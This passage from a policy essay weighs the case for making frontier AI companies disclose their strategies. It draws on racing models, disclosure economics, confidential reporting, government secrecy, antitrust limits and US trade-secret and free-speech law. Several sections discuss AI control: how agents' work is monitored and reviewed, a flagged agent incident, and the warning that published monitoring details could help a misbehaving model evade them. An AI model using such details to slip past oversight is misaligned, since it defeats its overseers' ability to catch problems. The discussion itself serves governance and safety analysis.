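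Advocates of publishing goals can cite the same table in reply. In its upper half, enmity affects the risk more than information does. Halving enmity cuts the risk from 50% to 33% if capabilities stay private, and from 52% to 30% if they are public. If companies published goals that their rivals could accept, losing would matter less to each company. Bostrom, who helped build the model, later warned about openness but made an exception for goals.

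The lower half supports a narrower kind of disclosure. When capabilities are private and enmity is high, the risk is 8%. Publishing only goals would halve enmity and reduce the risk to 5%, but publishing capabilities as well would raise it to 12%, above the original 8%. This conflicts with the proposals for preventing AI-enabled coups, which ask companies to reveal what their internal systems can do.

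Armstrong and colleagues' model does not directly link publication to enmity. They suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Publishing a goal might increase enmity. For example, a company that announced it would keep its strongest system for itself would give rivals more reason to hurry.

The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption and lets luck play a part. A parameter, m, sets how much a lead in score improves the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the result approaches that of the earlier model. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. In the paper's main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is the more dangerous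 condition only when m is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners adds too little to the chance of winning, and the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the harm of discovering a narrow one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is high when competitors are confident about how to turn resources into progress. Frontier AI companies seem closer to this case, since they spend enormous sums expecting more computing power to produce better models. A high m favors secrecy about capabilities, although nobody has measured m for AI.

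The historical cases concern governments, and they support both secrecy and openness. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States quickly built up its own arsenal. By 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information would have removed much of the reason to hurry.

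The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, intensified the space race. The United States had underestimated the Soviet program and given its own a low priority until the launch showed how close the race was, and four months later it put its own satellite into orbit. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret from 1979, when it assembled the first, until it dismantled them around 1990, and its rivals did not start a race. Both examples fit the theory that revealing progress can intensify a race, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence for it.

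All these models have teams choose their safety level once, but real companies can watch each other and respond, which makes a large difference to the argument. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can change their speed of development at any time, up to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. Once the leading company's capability gets ahead of safety, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The companies can race at full speed or keep pace with safety.

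Suppose a company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, and the rate of disaster is the same however far capability is ahead of safety. Companies cannot sustain keeping capability in pace with safety if that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β). They can sustain it, even if they are secretive, if the rate is at least (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1.

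Between the limits, secrecy matters because a company that races for a period L before its rival can see its progress gains a lead of L(1 − g). The longer that period, the more tempting it is to race. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company. Openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because two companies that both expect a race will still race.

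More transparency isn't always better, even when companies can respond. *Racing to Ruin*, another 2026 paper by the same economists, models companies that can permanently stop development, each unsure whether its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. In one example, each company puts the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8%. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, rational companies may still agree to stop together. If it arrives faster, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.6 periods, so between 0.6 and 2.3 periods everyone races until disaster. A disclosure rule that produced slow, partial news could therefore be worse than either secrecy or close monitoring, though the model's periods don't correspond to any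 real length of time.

Two other recent papers give some support to secrecy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competing countries and finds that being certain superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty widens the conditions in which a pause makes sense. Detailed forecasts from leading companies would reduce that uncertainty. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over five or more rounds. Their choices depended more on the state of the race than on the level of risk, and falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. A company that learns from a rival's disclosures that it is behind might do the same.

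Racing models are also a poor guide to concentrated private power. With µ = 1.5 and enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk of an AI disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model from about 50% to 75%, whether or not teams know each other's capabilities. They recommended encouraging teams to merge. But the model leaves out the public's welfare, so a safe AI counts as the best outcome whatever its owner does with it. A merger that makes a disaster less likely also removes a company that could have limited the winner's power.

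### Small companies and large ones

Every company that publishes its plans gives something up, but large companies are usually best able to use what others publish. If they gain the most from disclosure, a rule meant to limit concentrated private power could increase it.

European accounting law makes companies publish financial statements but requires less of those below certain size thresholds, which differ among countries. In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019) used these thresholds to study what happens when more companies have to publish. They explain in a VoxEU column that they measured whole markets, each consisting of one industry in one country, so that they could count both the harm to companies that revealed information and the benefit to companies that learned from it.

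Breuer and colleagues found that forcing companies to publish their accounts reduced both the number of companies that innovate and the average company's spending on innovation, but not total spending across an industry. Competitors, suppliers and customers learned from the published accounts, and larger companies gained the most, so innovation became concentrated in fewer, mostly larger companies. The results were similar for a German reform that enforced publication more strictly. According to Chicago Booth's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies*, the harm was greatest for smaller companies in niche markets with few competitors. Breuer and colleagues acknowledged that the concentration might be specific to the European setting.

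This is a problem for advocates of publication, because the total stayed up while the small companies dropped out. But accounts describe last year in figures that follow a standard format, and they can show a large competitor that some small market is profitable. An AI company's strategy describes what it will do next, which is more useful to a rival if it is specific, but a strategy is also much easier to write vaguely. Vague plans would hide a small company's intentions from its competitors, but they would hide a large company's intentions from the public just as well.

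Most of the companies in the European study were also nothing like Anthropic or Google. A law aimed at concentrated private power could exempt small developers, since it has no reason to include them. It is harder to decide whether to exempt companies that are large by any ordinary standard but depend on bigger ones.

Predation is the main danger of disclosure for companies short of finance. A predator cuts prices or spends heavily on competition to drive a rival out of the market, then profits from its absence. Published accounts can show the predator how long the rival's money will last. Bernard (2016), in *Is the risk of product market predation a cost of disclosure?*, tested whether private German firms fear this. The law required them to publish financial statements, but most didn't until a change in enforcement made ignoring the law more expensive. Before the change, the companies shortest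 of finance were more likely to avoid publication.

This pattern fits a fear of predatory competitors, but a company that is short of money may also hide its accounts so that customers and suppliers don't lose confidence. The study concerns what companies feared and does not prove that competitors would have attacked them. It is better evidence about enforcement, because a duty to publish achieved little while companies could ignore it with little consequence.

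The comparison with AI is closest for plans about money and computing power. If OpenAI had to publish how much cash its next model required and when it would need to raise more, Google or Meta could judge how long to keep prices low. Anthropic has a similar weakness, but Google, a competitor that sells it computing power and owns part of it, presumably already knows a good deal about its needs. If so, secrecy hides Anthropic's plans from the public better than from the competitor best placed to exploit them.

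### Collusion

When Denmark began publishing what buyers paid for ready-mixed concrete in the 1990s, prices rose. Brandeis had expected that disclosing bankers' fees to investors would lower them.

Hoping to strengthen competition, the Danish competition authority decided in 1993 to regularly publish the prices that individual companies actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions. In a 1997 paper, the economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that average prices of the reported grades rose by 15% to 20% within a year. They concluded that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase, and argued that publication had made it easier for the companies to compete less.

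Companies trying to keep prices high together can each gain by secretly undercutting the others, so the arrangement survives only if they can catch anyone who cheats. Competitors may never learn of a private discount, but when the government publishes everyone's prices, they find out quickly and can retaliate, so a discount brings little extra business. Brandeis and the Danish authority both counted on buyers to use the published figures, but in Denmark sellers used them more effectively.

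Collusion is unusually easy in concrete because one company's product is much like another's and is difficult to transport far, so each region has only a few sellers. AI models differ in quality, and the best one changes every few months, which makes it hard for companies to agree on a price or to tell a rival's price cut from an improvement in its model. Prices for ordinary users are also already public. The danger of collusion would be greater if companies had to publish what they charged large customers, or how much computing power they intended to sell in the coming year, because a few companies could use these figures to limit supply.

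Companies can also publish such information themselves. In a 2020 study, Bourveau, She and Žaldokas examined American companies' financial disclosures after governments had made cartels riskier, mainly through laws that let the first cartel member to confess escape punishment. They found that the companies began to disclose more detail about their customers, contracts and products, and that this change was associated with higher profits later. They interpreted the disclosures as a way for companies to coordinate without a secret agreement, since anyone can read a public filing and regulators can't easily object to openness. An earlier version of the study, *Naughty Firms, Noisy Disclosure*, cited concerns at the OECD that companies' own disclosures could harm competition.

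Descriptions of customers, contracts and products are much closer to an AI company's strategy than concrete prices are. But the evidence for collusion is more indirect, because profits could have risen for other reasons and nobody observed the companies coordinating. The disclosures were also voluntary. Companies that want to signal to each other will choose what to reveal, whereas a legislature can require them to publish facts that are useless for fixing prices, such as who appoints their directors.

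Catching cheats matters for safety as well as for cartels. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger of a disaster is moderate, companies can keep pace with safety research only if each would soon see that the other was secretly racing, and each holds back because its rival would respond. Cartels work in the same way, which is why an agreement to slow down worries some critics, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents and their profits. However, companies checking a slowdown need to know how far each other's internal models have advanced, but a safety rule need not publish the prices, customers and sales capacity they would need to check a cartel.

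## Two alternatives: confidential reports to governments, and direct limits on companies

Defenders of secrecy predict harm mostly from competitors reading a company's plans. Supporters of confidential reporting would avoid this by giving the sensitive parts only to regulators or auditors who are barred from publishing them. Advocates of direct limits instead object that public disclosure does too little, because publishing a company's plans does not reduce its power.

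### Telling the government but not the public

Outsiders can usually tell when a company is becoming more powerful, because it hires, builds and sells more. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that an AI company might show none of these signs. If it used its best models to improve its own algorithms, it could advance very quickly without new data centers, and nobody outside could test models it never released. The company, or a small group inside it, could gain abilities that rival a state's before anyone else noticed.

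Their example starts from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, so that after a year the same performance takes a third of the computing power. If an internal model raised this to ninefold, the company would make a year's progress in six months, since 9^(1/2) = 3. This was hypothetical in 2025, but in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR measured performance on well-specified tasks, not the efficiency of algorithms, so the match between the two figures is partly a coincidence. Still, anyone tracking only Anthropic's hardware would have missed the change.

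Stix and colleagues propose "targeted transparency." Before using a highly advanced model internally, a company would write a document describing what the model can do, how it performed in tests, and what safety measures apply. It would share the document with selected recipients, including employees with security clearance and the relevant government agencies. The company would also restrict who could use the model and for what, and set up a board to oversee internal use. In return, the government might offer access to energy and help with security.

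Stix and colleagues looked for precedents in industries where a new product can do harm before it goes on sale. A chemical manufacturer that wants to test-market a new substance must first show the US Environmental Protection Agency that the substance poses no unreasonable risk, and must then keep to the quantity and number of exposed people it declared. This is much stronger than targeted transparency, because the agency can refuse. But Stix and colleagues addressed their recommendations to companies, so an agency that received a worrying document would have no new power to act on it.

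### Dividing the information

Charnock and colleagues worked out which facts should go to whom. Their proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also buy it. They would divide the information roughly as follows:

| Subject | What the company would publish | What it would give to auditors or regulators |
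|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Test scores and a broad account of how internal models differ from public ones | Detailed figures on computing power and, before publication, how internal models are related to public ones |
| Use | The kinds of work the models do | Which parts of the training process they work on, and how independently |
| Safeguards | A general description, redacted where necessary | How the monitoring works and how the company tests it |
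| Governance | A summary of prohibited uses and staff policies | Which employees can use the models, and details of audits |

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. California already requires confidential summaries about internal use, though Charnock and colleagues found that the law does not specify what the summaries must contain.

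Competition is only one of their reasons for keeping some facts private. A company that must publish every weakness it finds has a reason not to look hard for them, and a description of its monitoring could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, evade it. These are good reasons to withhold the details of safeguards, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of people who can use a company's strongest model.

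Charnock and colleagues do ask for the approximate number and seniority of those people, noting that this would help outsiders judge how concentrated control is. But they leave it off their list of four priorities for companies that won't disclose everything. The four are the differences between internal and public models, the safeguards, the model behaviors the company watches for, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. That list is well suited to preventing accidents, but someone worried about concentrated private power would put access first.

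*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026), also from Apollo Research, proposes that governments track how much of companies' AI research has been turned over to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. At Anthropic, agents led 26% of this research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them.

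Pistillo and colleagues mainly worry that humans will lose control of AI, but the same trend also affects how power is divided among humans. When an AI agent takes over a job, the company has one fewer employee who might refuse an order or report it.

They propose measures that companies would find difficult to answer with boilerplate. A company would plant flaws in its agents' work and report how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security officials test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray feeds. The company would also report how long people take to deal with a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. At 50 reviews a week, a burst of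 5,000 flags would take about two years to clear, although staff could presumably work faster in an emergency.

The most relevant part of each company's report would be a list of the decisions that only humans may make, such as whether to begin a large training run. Companies could give these reports to the government in confidence, publish them, or do both. Pistillo and colleagues want outsiders to check the reports either way, because confidential reports can also be false.

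### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best available test of what an outsider with confidential access can achieve. At Anthropic's invitation, METR's staff spent August 12 to October 29, 2026 examining data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewing employees. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

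METR also had the right to publish its overall conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of its report. The report included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

METR publicly gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the speedup and attributed roughly 80% of it to AI's help with the research. It had also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Nobody could have discovered that from the public version alone, so a confidential reader improved the public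 record in this case.

The public could not check METR's reasoning, and METR admitted that people would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. This reliance mattered more because METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret the evidence.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster." The second reason is serious, and it fits the models in which revealing capabilities makes a race more dangerous. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, and because its commercial interest and the public's safety called for the same redactions, an outsider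 can't tell which of the two motivated them.

Some of the missing information would have been of little use to a competitor. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but the check was dropped partway through. A single percentage would have let readers compare the company's use of computing power with its stated goals.

Redactions have sometimes been lighter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But that study was about whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, while the November one was about how fast a company was advancing and why, which is closer to the strategic information that advocates of publication want.

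METR also depends on the companies for access. It accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies let it use their models for free. This doesn't seem to have stopped it from criticizing them. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR access again three months later. Another company might have refused, since companies are not required to give METR access.

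### When the government keeps the secret

A regulator could demand what METR could get only if companies offered it. The public might still learn nothing, and the US government's conduct in 2026 is discouraging on that point.

On May 5, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists test their new models before release. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website by May 11. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. Pistillo and colleagues want what appears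 to be the same body, under a newer name, to set the standard for reports on AI research.

The executive order led to a framework under which companies voluntarily submit advanced models for government review. In August, the administration told a few companies invited to a briefing that it would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* describes worries that companies left out of the briefing would know too little about the program to join. The secrecy may therefore have weakened the reviews.

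Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On October 30, despite a September agreement with the group, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework itself, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identified the "trusted partners" who could use a model before its release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) explains that the government withheld them partly because the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted. Here, information that companies reported in confidence became a reason to hide a government decision. The public can't find out who gets early access to the strongest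 AI, either from the companies or from the officials who approve the names.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products and which customers may use them, with no oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. Confidential reporting can thus join private power to state power, because officials who decide when a company may sell its model can reward friends, punish critics and protect the companies they favor. The same could happen if companies traded transparency for energy and security, as Stix and colleagues suggest. In an older example, U.S. Steel had a private understanding with President Roosevelt, was open with him and got gentler treatment.

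Nobody has shown that officials have used the framework this way, but that is not very reassuring when the government holds all the evidence. Officials could have legitimate reasons for some of the secrecy. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a critical commentary, usefully distinguishes details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, which should stay secret, from the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it, which need not.

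The framework is also an unusually poor version of confidential reporting. It is voluntary, and the administration has not published its legal basis. A legislature could write a better one that kept the reports confidential but made the rules, recipients and any penalties public. It could also have the reports sent to people who don't answer to the president, such as legislators from both parties, as Forethought proposed for preventing coups.

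### Limiting what companies may do

Even a well-informed regulator needs the power to act. Advocates of direct limits would establish that power first and put less emphasis on gathering information.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the dispute over AI as "a fight about power, not progress." It says companies hoard power through "asymmetric control over information," but also by controlling infrastructure, weakening workers' and consumers' choices, and supporting political allies. Publication would directly affect only the first of these. The institute therefore puts much of its hope in organized opposition. It cites the Netherlands and Chile, where local activism led to a pause in data center construction, as evidence that people can stop a company's plans by pressuring a government that controls something the company needs.

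Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose a more detailed legal program in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argue that a few companies dominate the layers on which everyone else's applications depend. They favor rules set in advance over antitrust suits, which come after the harm, and warn that waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves economically and politically. Their proposals include applying the law that governs networks and utilities and creating public alternatives to private services.

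Google, as Anthropic's supplier, part-owner and rival, is a good example of what such limits would change.

- Structural separation stops a company from operating in two layers at once. Google might have to give up either its cloud business or its AI models.
- A non-discrimination duty would let Google keep both, but it would have to sell computing power to rival developers on fair and equal terms.
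- Merger control could prevent Google from buying the rest of Anthropic.

None of these depends on what Google intends. A disclosure rule can fail if a company is vague, changes its mind or lies, but a company barred from owning a cloud business can't abuse one.

Narechania and Sitaraman's program depends partly on their claim that the industry's basic structure is stable enough to regulate. This claim has held up better for computing power, whose ownership has become more concentrated, than for models, where the number of competitive developers has grown. Rules for cloud companies therefore look like a safer choice than rules that assume today's leading developers will keep their lead.

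The limits would also miss the kind of power that outsiders know least about, a company's exclusive control of a model. OpenAI rents most of its computing power, so separating cloud providers from model developers would not stop it from keeping a stronger model for itself. A non-discrimination duty could even make the race closer by giving more developers the means to compete, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors usually mean more risk. To limit exclusive control, a legislature would need something like the chemical rules, with a regulator that could refuse or restrict internal use.

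### Transparency washing and the need to know

Some opponents of disclosure think it does harm because companies can use openness to deflect demands for real limits, a practice they call transparency washing. In their account, a company publishes long documents, takes part in consultations about what the next ones should contain, and cites them whenever someone proposes a law that would restrict it.

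Charnock and colleagues favor disclosure but concede two points that support the charge. Companies could do no more than a proposed standard requires. They could also use disclosures from competitors with weaker safeguards to argue that their own are good enough. Confidential reporting is open to the same abuse, perhaps more so, because a company can tell the public that regulators have seen everything, and nobody can check what the regulators thought.

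It is much harder to show that disclosure has displaced limits that would otherwise have passed. Much of the industry's political money has gone to a network campaigning for light regulation, which suggests that many of its donors don't expect published documents to protect them from regulation. The Bureau of Corporations is also a counterexample, since its findings on oil contributed to a new law and to the suit that broke up Standard Oil. Its history suggests that the charge that disclosure displaces limits is most persuasive when a company writes the disclosure itself and nobody with legal power has to respond to it.

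Regulators also need a great deal of information to enforce direct limits. Under a non-discrimination duty on Google, for example, a regulator would have to use internal records to compare what Anthropic pays for chips, and how long it waits for them, with how Google treats its own AI lab. An authority judging whether Amazon had gained control of Anthropic would have needed the terms on which Amazon's notes converted into shares. A limit on internal use would be the most demanding because, if Stix and colleagues are right, a company could break it without any outward sign. Pistillo and colleagues similarly argue that a government can't use emergency powers to intervene in a process unless it can see it.

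But little of this information concerns a company's goals. Most of it doesn't have to be public, and some of it probably shouldn't be. If a regulator published what each large customer paid for computing power, the few companies that sell it could use the figures as the Danish concrete makers did. The public would still need to know which limits apply, how often the regulator has checked compliance, and what it did when a company broke one.

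## Trade secrets, free speech and how much a government can make a company publish

AI companies would soon challenge in court any law that ordered them to publish their plans. In the United States, they would argue that the government was taking their trade secrets without paying for them and forcing them to speak. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has already used both arguments against a California law on training data, and a federal appeals court is now considering them. Judges have so far been fairly willing to let governments demand facts about a company and its products, but much less willing to let them demand predictions and opinions, which make up a large part of any strategy.

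### What counts as a trade secret

Under both California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The federal definition covers financial, business and technical information and explicitly includes plans, so a company's strategy can qualify.

AI companies can usually show that they guard their secrets. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes typical precautions. Every xAI employee signs a confidentiality agreement, staff can see only the datasets they need and only while they need them, and the company runs simulated break-ins.

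Value is harder to prove, because the company must show that secrecy gives it an advantage. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that this is easier to show for specific instructions than for general descriptions, which give competitors little to copy. For example, xAI could reveal that it filters its training data without revealing the rule that makes its filter better than anyone else's. A company also loses protection for any information it publishes. OpenAI can no longer claim that the figures on its log-perplexity chart are secret, though it can still protect the ones it left out.

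### When publication takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data on health, safety and the environment before it could sell its pesticides. Congress changed the confidentiality rules twice, so the Court divided the data by when Monsanto submitted it. Before October 1972, the law did not guarantee confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy and lost nothing that the Constitution protected. From then until September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets and the law guaranteed their protection, so publishing that data could be a taking. After that, Monsanto knew the agency could publish its safety data and submitted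 it anyway in exchange for permission to sell, so publication was part of a bargain rather than a taking. The Court also refused to block the law, since Monsanto could sue the government for compensation.

A legislature is in the strongest position if it announces a disclosure rule before companies create the information. Hattingh argues that this makes the present an important moment for AI, because companies have not yet had time to form reasonable expectations about what they may keep secret.

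Where no such bargain exists, courts usually weigh the economic harm to the owner, what the owner reasonably expected when investing, and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose. This test comes from Penn Central v. New York City, a 1978 case about building above a railroad station. Courts skip the weighing when the government simply appropriates property, for example by seizing land for a road, which is called a "per se" taking.

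In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston ruled against a Massachusetts disclosure law despite its good purpose. The law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so could reduce health risks. The companies argued that competitors would use the lists to copy their brands. In passages that xAI's lawyers now quote, the lead opinion called the possible economic impact "potentially tremendous" and said that a state destroying valuable secrets must "show more than a possible beneficial effect." There was also a less damaging way to inform the government, since federal law already let cigarette makers file a combined list that named neither companies nor brands.

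The bargain in Monsanto may also apply only to dangerous products. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the government argued that raisin growers had accepted its demands by choosing to sell raisins. The Supreme Court rejected this, writing, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." Advocates of publication would say that frontier AI is closer to pesticides than to raisins, and many of the industry's leaders have called it dangerous. But Monsanto's data were about the hazards of its product, so the precedent gives good support to a rule about dangerous capabilities and less to a rule about which markets a company intends to enter.

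### When publication is compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a speaker's right to stay silent, even about facts. Courts test laws that compel speech in three main ways:

- Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Most laws fail.
- Under the intermediate test from Central Hudson (1980), which covers commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
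- Under the lenient test from Zauderer (1985), the government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to its interest and does not burden speech unduly.

Philip Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. He told them that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could require him to disclose the possible costs.

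X Corp. v. Bonta (2024) was about a much more contentious subject. A California law required large social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech and disinformation. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California against xAI, explains how the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, analyzed the law. The court said a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech, but its "opinions about and reasons for those policies" are "different in character and kind." It applied strict scrutiny to the reporting requirement and found that the law probably failed it.

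The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had reached a different result about making companies publish their reasons in Chamber of Commerce v. SEC (2023). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had required companies to explain why they were buying back their own shares, partly so that investors could tell whether executives were doing it to raise their own pay. The court decided that these explanations were factual and uncontroversial, and rejected the free speech claim. It still threw out the rule, because the agency had not properly answered the objections it received or analyzed the costs.

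The two decisions are compatible if the subject of a required disclosure matters as much as its form. A company's reason for buying its own shares concerns a transaction with its investors, while its reason for leaving a racist post online is a position in a political argument. An AI company's reason for keeping its best model to itself could be of either kind, since the company might describe it as a business decision or as a view about who should have access to dangerous technology.

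Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez, a 2–1 Ninth Circuit ruling of November 9, 2026 on two California climate disclosure laws, is the closest precedent for strategy reports. According to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), the court treated a company's figures for its own emissions and those from the energy it buys as commercial speech. The requirement to report them survived intermediate scrutiny because they were facts about the company's operations that could affect investors' decisions. The court found the emissions of suppliers and customers too remote from the company's own business, and the requirement to report those probably failed strict scrutiny.

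The second law required companies to report their climate-related financial risks and what they were doing about them. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the court, in a preliminary ruling, found this probably unconstitutional because it forced companies into "predictive, subjective, and potentially ideological judgments" about risks, strategy and future operations. Judge Bennett, who dissented in part, would also have blocked the disclosure of emissions figures, since he thought that facts about a company don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful.

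If the ruling stands, a western state could probably make an AI company report how many chips it used last year, but would find it much harder to make the company explain what it expects to do with them over the next five years.

Another difficulty is that commercial speech depends on a transaction that the information helps someone judge. Customers and investors have such a transaction, but a citizen worried about a company's political power usually doesn't. If a legislature justified a disclosure law only by the danger of private power, the law might face strict scrutiny. It could instead require many of the same facts for the benefit of investors. But a model that nobody outside the company can use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, has no customers to inform.

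### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post on their websites a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build each system. The summary must cover twelve topics, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). They include:

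- who owns or supplied the data, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how many data points the datasets contain, which the developer may give as a range, and of what types;
- how the data serve the purpose of the system;
- whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data;
- how the developer cleaned or modified them, and why;
- when the developer collected them and first used them.

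The law applies to any system, free or paid, made available to Californians since January 2022. It exempts systems built solely for security, aircraft operation or national defense, but makes no exception for trade secrets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the law has no minimum company size and sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

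xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and published a short summary of its own the next day. It argued that competitors who learned where its data came from would immediately acquire whatever sources they were missing. The size of its datasets and its cleaning methods were secrets too. The law was a per se taking, in its view, because the right to exclude others is the whole point of a trade secret. If the court preferred to weigh the Penn Central factors, xAI said, it had begun investing in early 2023, a year before anyone introduced the bill, and the public would gain almost nothing. Consumers care how well a model performs, and only rivals know what to do with a list of datasets.

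xAI asked for strict scrutiny on its free speech claim, arguing that the law dictated what it must say and that the law's exemptions favored some purposes over others. The company also called the law unconstitutionally vague, since a developer could not know whether a "high-level" summary meant 100 words or 100 pages.

The property claim had weaknesses from the beginning. Hattingh knew of nobody who had ever won a per se takings claim over a trade secret, and noted that the law would destroy the secret without transferring it to anyone, which makes the comparison with seizing land awkward. California could also say that disclosure was a condition of doing business there. That reply is weaker for models released before the law existed, because companies can't go back and choose not to release them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law*, thought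 other companies' practices would matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted very general summaries, and if California accepted those, xAI would have to show why its own summary had to reveal more.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He agreed that xAI could sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of winning, and he found that xAI had not shown one on any of its three claims.

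The property claim failed because it was too general. Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI never alleged that it used datasets nobody else had or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI also conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use." A company that describes its secret precisely enough to protect it may give some of it away, although courts can seal documents to prevent that.

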